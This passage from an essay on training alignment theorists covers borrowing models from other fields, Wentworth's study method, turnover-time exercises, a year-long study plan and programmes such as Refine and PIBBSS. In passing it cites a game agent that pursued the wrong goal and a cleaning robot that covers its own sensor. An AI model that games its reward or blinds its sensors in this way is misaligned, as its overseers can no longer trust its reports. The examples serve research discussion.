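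The second step seldom gives a simple yes or no. Singular learning theory assumes a kind of learning that engineers don't use, yet local measurements based on it have been informative. When an assumption fails, the theorist may only need to change the model or trust it in fewer cases. The danger is that the theorist keeps citing the original theorem when its conditions no longer hold.

The analogy with evolution shows why the third step is needed. Its modest version predicts that if two goals always coincide during training, an AI system may follow the wrong one when they later conflict. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The experiment supports the prediction without any appeal to biology. The sharp left turn also makes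 a prediction, but it depends on a match between human culture and some future event in AI that no one can check yet.

The test can reject good models. Einstein dropped nearly correct equations for gravity because they conflicted with something he wrongly believed about weak fields. When a model fails the test, the mistake may be in the theorist's understanding of the new setting rather than in the model. Because so little is settled in alignment, it seems better to record which assumption failed and set the model aside than to reject it permanently.

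The test also takes different kinds of knowledge. A textbook or a specialist can supply a model's assumptions, but checking them in the new setting requires an understanding of alignment, which a physicist or an economist may lack.

### The tally

In these cases, deep knowledge of one field has worked better than broad study of many. People with serious training in the source field brought debate, singular learning theory and computational mechanics to alignment, and all three have led to experiments as well as theorems. Thornley's use of decision theory is a similar case. Wentworth's broad search produced one model that he had to correct and one that led to a solid theorem. People outside biology made the evolution analogy famous, and it has raised good questions but settled few of them.

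The comparison is unfair to breadth in some ways. Natural latents draw on several fields at once, and no specialist had combined those fields for this purpose. Wentworth had also studied for years, so his work is little evidence of what a person could do after one course in each subject. The specialists' successes don't show that depth was enough either, since each had to learn about alignment or machine learning to see where their theory might fit.

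The larger problem is that people remember only some attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generalists tried 200 models and two lasted, while specialists tried ten and three lasted. The success rates would be 1% and 30%, but someone who saw only the surviving models would count two and three. If each generalist's attempt took a week and each specialist's took half a year, however, the two groups would have done about equally well for the time they spent. Nobody has counted the attempts in alignment or the hours spent on them.

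The list also leaves out some successes, because people tend to forget that an idea was borrowed once it works well. Researchers who train AI systems talk about reward and reinforcement every day, but few of them think about how the terms came from experiments on animals.

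## How to build breadth deliberately

Someone can spend years studying many fields and still fail to notice when one of their models applies. Wentworth's essays contain most of a method for avoiding this, although he never set it out as a single procedure. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Keep a list of 10 to 20 unsolved problems.
2. Choose a field that bears on several of them, or that offers a way to model something the student can't yet model.
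3. Make a quick first pass through the field.
4. For each model worth keeping, write down the pattern that signals it, the questions it suggests and the assumptions it needs.
5. Practise spotting the pattern in unfamiliar settings, with no hint about which model to use.
6. Try the model on a problem from the list.
7. Stop there, or go deeper if the trial gave a reason to.

The test for a borrowed frame begins with a list of its assumptions, although Wentworth doesn't ask for one. A student can write this list most easily while the course is fresh.

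### A list of unsolved problems

The advice to keep a list of problems is older than alignment research. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs for thirty years, had worked near physicists such as Feynman and Fermi and wanted to know why they achieved so much more than other able people. In *You and Your Research* (2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, he said that most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems and are looking for a way to attack them. When a new idea bears on one of them, he said, they drop everything else and pursue it.

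Gian-Carlo Rota, in *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught* (1997), credits similar advice to Feynman, who told people to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind and test every new trick or result against each of them. Most tests fail, but occasionally one succeeds, and other people wonder how the person did it. Both accounts describe scientists who succeeded and leave out people who kept a list and got nothing from it.

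Hamming and Wentworth would put different problems on the list. Hamming thought a problem was important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, so he ruled out time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Wentworth's list, given in *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand*, once included time travel, along with fusion power, ageing, a flying broomstick and genetically engineering a dragon. He used it to choose courses and to practise, and a dragon is good practice because it raises questions about lift, metabolism and growth. A theorist who wants results as well as practice needs some problems that Hamming would accept.

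A long list of problems gives a student many more chances to use what they learn. Suppose a new field has a 5% chance of containing a useful model for any one problem. If the student has 15 unrelated problems, the chance that the field helps with at least one is 54%.

For alignment, Wentworth suggests asking how to use a complete description of an *E. coli* bacterium's chemistry to work out what the bacterium believes and wants. A student might add the cleaning robot that covers its sensor, and then several problems outside alignment, where it is easier to test an idea.

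Beginners may need someone else to choose their problems. In 2021 Wentworth took on an apprentice, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. They planned to spend several months practising on hard problems outside alignment. Wentworth wrote in a later comment on his post *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021) that this practice never properly got going. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom over what to work on, and thought in hindsight that he should have assigned problems at first and taught problem choice later.

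### Choosing a field and making a first pass

Wentworth chose most of his college courses because they seemed relevant to at least one problem on his list, and usually more than one. Control theory fits this standard well because it applies to the cleaning robot, to how an ageing body regulates itself and to government budgets. Wentworth told a reader of *Study Guide* that introductory chemistry is worth taking, but that later chemistry courses tend to concern particular materials, such as polymers or ceramics, and teach little that applies elsewhere.

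A student can't choose a field they have never heard of. One of Aysajan's first tasks was therefore to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in the catalogue of either MIT or Caltech, which is a low-effort way to learn what there is to study.

How far a first pass through a field should go depends on its purpose. Wentworth also lists learning the jargon well enough to talk to people in the field, and learning enough to tell an expert from a quack. Both matter to a theorist who expects to ask specialists for help, as Einstein asked Grossmann. The pass can end when the student can name the field's main models, say roughly when each applies, and ask a specialist a sensible question.

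*Study Guide* recommends the following subjects, among others, for these reasons:

| Subject | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Programming and data structures | Estimating how long a computation will take |
| Linear algebra | Describing anything with many dimensions |
| Mechanics and differential equations | Modelling most things that change over time, at least in principle |
| Convex optimisation | Finding the best choice under constraints |
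| Bayesian probability and causality | Turning intuitions about the world into probabilistic models |
| Information theory | Turning intuitions about agents into mathematics |
| Microeconomics | The basis of many models of agents, including markets |
| Game theory | Bargaining, signalling and contracts between people who know different things |
| Algorithms | Telling easy problems from hard ones |
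| Biology | Examples of agents that evolved |
| Machine learning | Examples of agents that people trained, and practice in combining many skills |
| Control theory | Feedback, for which the basics are enough |
| Dynamical systems | Chaos, which is central to Wentworth's work on abstraction |
| Statistical mechanics | A second view of probability and information, with physical examples |

Some of these choices are unusual. Linear algebra became a standard course at American colleges only in the 1950s and 1960s, and Wentworth expects convex optimisation and Bayesian probability to become standard too. He says that not taking statistical mechanics was probably his biggest mistake in choosing undergraduate courses.

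A reader pointed out that, despite his advice to skip prerequisites, he still recommends calculus, linear algebra and probability, which nearly everything else requires. He also thinks students should take physics and calculus together, since each makes little sense without the other. His advice therefore applies mainly to the theoretical courses that mathematics departments put before the applied ones.

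Skipping ahead works better for a student who sees the material twice. Before a course began, Wentworth would go through a book or a set of lectures on the same subject, so the class was his second exposure. This made the course easier and let him keep reasonable grades without much extra work. A second source by a different author also gives the student new examples to compare with the old ones. Wentworth also sat in on half a dozen courses at universities where he had no affiliation.

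Wentworth warns that the advice is not for students who already struggle with a normal course load. One reader thought nobody could cover the whole list in a reasonable time, and finding good mentors mattered more than any reading list. Others wanted to add stochastic processes, cryptography, logic and philosophy. A student with a list of problems can use it to choose which subjects to try next, without settling these arguments in general.

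### Recording a model

*Study Guide* contains a small example of why a student should write down assumptions. Wentworth says that people can deduce causes from correlations if they have more than two variables. A commenter replied that they must also assume that separate effects don't cancel out. Suppose exercise makes people hungry, hunger makes them gain weight, and exercise also burns weight off directly. If these effects cancel out, hunger and weight won't be correlated, even though hunger causes weight gain. A student who had recorded only Wentworth's summary would conclude that hunger has no effect on weight.

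The record of each frame can be short. *Framing Practicum*, Wentworth's series of exercises, covers eleven frames, including stable equilibrium, incentives and dynamic programming, and breaks each into a trigger (the pattern to look for) and an action (the questions to ask after finding it). The exercise on turnover time is a good one to work through because the only mathematics it needs is division.

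Turnover time is the typical time a part of a system lasts before another replaces it. Cells, for instance, constantly break down their proteins and make new ones. If a system holds a stock of S parts and F parts pass through it per day, the average part stays for S/F days. One reader of the exercise used Lake Constance, which holds 48 cubic kilometres of water and receives 370 cubic metres a second, so its turnover time is about four years. A student's record of the frame might look like this:

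| | Turnover time |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Many parts that arrive, leave or change state |
| Questions | How long would the system take to recover from a disturbance? What happens much faster than that, and what happens much more slowly? |
| Assumptions | The flow is steady, and the parts come and go independently |

The *Framing Practicum* exercise illustrates the assumption of independence with a box of air. If someone lets a pulse of air into one side and the molecules rarely collide, the pressure evens out in about the time a typical molecule takes to cross the box. In denser air, the molecules push one another along, so that estimate may be wrong.

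### Practising recognition

The exercise asks for three examples of turnover unlike any the student has seen before, with an estimate for each. They don't have to be good or useful, and the whole task should take 15 to 30 minutes. Here are three answers with invented numbers:

| System | Stock | Flow | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's banknotes | 4 billion | 800 million a year | 5 years |
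| Patients in a hospital | 600 | 100 a day | 6 days |
| Examples for training an AI model | 2 million | 50,000 a week | 40 weeks |

As a bonus exercise, the reader can identify what acts on each system much faster or much more slowly than its turnover time. The hospital has nearly the same patients throughout a one-hour power cut, so its managers can treat them as fixed. The local population ages over decades, so the mix of patients has time to adjust at every stage.

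The way parts leave also matters. Suppose the company finds that all 2 million training examples contain the same kind of mistake and makes sure that new ones don't. If it discards the oldest examples first, the last bad one is gone after 40 weeks. If it discards examples at random, 37% of the bad ones remain after 40 weeks, and getting down to 5% takes about 120 weeks.

The record has a more serious gap, and the student should fill it by adding a third assumption, that all the parts have about the same chance of leaving. Suppose the hospital introduces a rule that covers only newly admitted patients. If all patients are equally likely to leave on a given day, about 69% of those in the hospital will come under the rule after a week, and 90% after about 14 days. Now suppose instead that of every 100 people admitted, 95 stay for two days and five stay for 82. The average stay is still six days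 and the hospital still has 600 patients, but 410 of them are long-stay. Only 38% of patients will come under the rule after a week, and it will take 70 days to reach 90%.

That addition is useful in alignment. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 copies of a model running and starts 2,000 new ones an hour, so the average copy runs for five hours. The company discovers a dangerous fault and fixes it only in new copies. The simple estimate is that fewer than 1% of the faulty copies will remain after a day. But suppose 3% of the copies the company starts run for four days and the rest run for a little over two hours. The average is still five hours, but the long-running copies make up more than half of the 10,000, just as long-stay patients fill most of the beds. More than 40% of the faulty copies would still be running a day later, and the company would have to find and stop them separately.

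The frame also helps with ageing, one of the problems on Wentworth's list. Cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, so damage to those proteins can't simply pile up for decades. Either the damage is in something that lasts much longer, such as the proteins in the lens of the eye, or some slower change is making cells damage their proteins faster or repair them less. The frame doesn't identify the cause, but it narrows the search and gives the student a good reason to go deeper into biology, starting with which parts of the body last for decades. If the trial had led nowhere, the student could have kept the record and moved on to another field.

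Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022), which describes the training he gave at MATS, gives two reasons for exercises like this. Looking for new applications of an idea should help people notice others later. It also pushes them towards borderline cases, which show what the idea depends on, as the hospital example did.

### Other drills

*Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* suggests several other kinds of question. Some describe a problem in everyday language and ask what to search for, or describe a system and ask which equations govern it. These resemble real research because the student isn't told which model applies. Others describe a fault and ask what probably caused it and what to test next. For example, suppose the cleaning robot's sensor reports a spotless floor, but its dust bag weighs the same as yesterday. A student might suspect that the sensor is covered and test this by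 dropping flour in front of the robot.

A student can also look for flaws in a proposed solution, say which of several causes the evidence rules out, or rewrite a paper's abstract in plain language and explain why the result matters.

Wentworth cautions that, apart from coursework, he never made heavy use of exercises himself. He designed these to imitate what he had done naturally while working on hard problems, and he thinks they would probably build the same skills faster. The experiments on comparing cases give some independent support to drills that compare examples from different fields. The student could get closer to the training in those experiments by matching up the parts of two answers, such as a banknote with a patient and a new design with a new rule.

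Wentworth's work with Aysajan led him to put the skill of thinking of concrete examples first. They had covered a lot of technical material early on, largely through framing exercises, before he realised that Aysajan also needed to practise this skill. *MATS Models* includes a drill for it, in which a student reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to describe a specific case that fits it. A partner objects whenever the case is too vague, though Wentworth found that almost nobody objects often enough.

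A new example can also be empty, meaning that it fits the frame but suggests nothing new to measure or try. The *Framing Practicum* exercise on comparative advantage describes two orchards. One gives up half a crate of bananas for each extra crate of apples, and the other gives up a whole crate. If the first grows one more crate of apples and the second one fewer, their owner gains half a crate of bananas and has just as many apples. A reader who worked in a biology laboratory applied the idea to cells, some of which keep the ability to become many types while others specialise. But the reader's colleagues already had great success describing cells as control systems, and the reader asked what economics could predict beyond "repackaging known mechanisms". A student can ask the same question about any match.

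### A year in hours

A year of full-time study is about 2,000 hours. This plan uses 15 problems and eight fields, with about five models from each field:

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the problem list and talking to people who work on the problems | 200 |
| First passes through eight fields, 90 hours each | 720 |
| Recording 40 models and practising recognition | 180 |
| Trying the models on the problems | 400 |
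| Going deeper into the two most useful fields, 150 hours each | 300 |
| Writing up results and getting criticism | 200 |

The first line follows Hamming, who for years spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his time, thinking only about the large questions in his field. Counting practice and trials, each field gets about 160 hours and the two favourites about 310. Eight fields is a compromise in the study-time model between the best number when returns come early and the best number when there is a threshold.

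Matching each of 40 models with each of 15 problems gives 600 combinations. Five minutes on each takes 50 hours, which leaves 35 hours for each of the ten most promising. It would help to study fields in pairs that share a pattern, such as control theory and microeconomics, to compare cases from each. Someone with only ten hours a week would need about four years.

If three months pass without a serious trial, something has gone wrong. The student may be taking courses to avoid the problems, as Mayer saw people do. Other bad signs are that every example in the student's records comes from the textbook, or that one favourite model seems to fit all 15 problems. The best check is to show a promising match to a specialist in the source field. If the specialist keeps finding assumptions the student missed, the first passes are too quick and the student should study fewer fields.

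### AI tutors and AI literature search

AI can speed up much of this work, but experiments suggest that how much students learn depends heavily on how they use it. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard students learned more than twice as much physics from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a lesson in class, and in less time. The same year, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on math practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

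Today's AI systems are much better than the ones in these experiments, but better AI also makes it easier for students to skip the thinking. Neither experiment tested whether students could recognise, in another field, what they had learned. Students need to practise that skill, so they should probably look for a match alone before asking an AI for one. The AI can then act as the partner who objects to vague examples. It can also write short descriptions of systems from many fields without saying which model fits each, which is practice that courses seldom provide.

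Errors are a particular problem for people who study many fields lightly. One reader of *Study Guide*, whose background was in philosophy and animal behaviour, wanted to learn how language models work by talking to them, but worried that they would make things up and that a beginner couldn't tell. Language models have become more reliable since then, but a beginner is still badly placed to catch the remaining mistakes. A textbook is worth consulting to check the assumptions behind any theoretical model the student plans to use.

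AI may also steer people towards familiar subjects. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, describes a *Nature* study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study examined AI in research generally, so it doesn't show that AI literature searches miss distant fields. Still, someone using AI to find a model could guard against the risk by asking it for candidates from several unlike fields and for the best reason to reject each one.

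### What training programmes found

Several programmes have tried to produce alignment theorists with unusual ideas, although none has tested this routine. The AI company Conjecture ran Refine from August to October 2022 to try to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that newcomers usually learn from established researchers and absorb their assumptions. Refine therefore gave its five participants a generalist mentor, Adam Shimi. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing.

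None of the five participants met the target. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. He thought he had advertised in too narrow a set of communities to attract, say, a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had selected more strongly for people who were ready to do independent research, and had spent more time early on finding holes in participants' models of alignment and surveying existing work.

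Shimi also came to doubt the target, because producing people with new agendas still leaves them to work out what would solve the problem. The target was demanding for a three-month programme. Even if each of the five participants had a 30% chance of meeting it, all five would fail about one time in six. Refine also taught its participants little from other technical fields, so the result is better evidence about short programmes than about breadth.

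PIBBSS, a research initiative, recruits people who already know another field. Its fellowship pairs doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with alignment mentors for three months. The 20 fellows in 2022 came from fields including computational neuroscience, evolutionary biology and the humanities. The organisers were pleased overall, but their published reflections don't assess the individual projects. Some former fellows later worked at Anthropic or became full-time PIBBSS researchers. In 2024 the fellows were more senior, and PIBBSS reported that their work was more sophisticated and complete. It also planned to rebalance its research directions.

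The best-known result linked to PIBBSS is probably the fractal that Adam Shai and his colleagues found inside a language model. The Alignment Forum lists Shai's post about it under the initiative's name. That work came from people with serious training in another field, and so did the better results in 2024, if seniority explains them. PIBBSS's record is therefore better evidence for recruiting specialists than for training generalists. But Shimi noted that PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

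AFFINE's first seminar, in 2026, had thirty participants, most of them with a scientific or technical background. For a month they mostly taught one another, using an app where people listed topics they could explain. The organisers had trouble persuading them that nobody would judge their output, and eventually told them to look in the right direction and not to expect much progress in a month. The organisers plan to begin the next seminar with the hard problems and leave more time for unscheduled discussion.

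AFFINE reports that participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. Nobody compared them with similar people who didn't attend, and the organisers say the numbers don't matter. All five Refine participants said they would highly recommend that programme, which is a reason to agree with the organisers.

ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth praised, can't show much about training, because it attracts people who already work on hard problems.

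Wentworth's 2022 workshops for MATS took about an hour a day, four days a week, for six weeks. One participant, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, found some of the prompts very effective for generating ideas. Wentworth wrote at the time that he had no idea whether the workshops taught lasting skills. By the end of 2024 he had concluded, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, that there is no substitute for years of technical study. That fits the five or six years his own studies took. On that view, the 2,000-hour plan would be only the first of several years of study.
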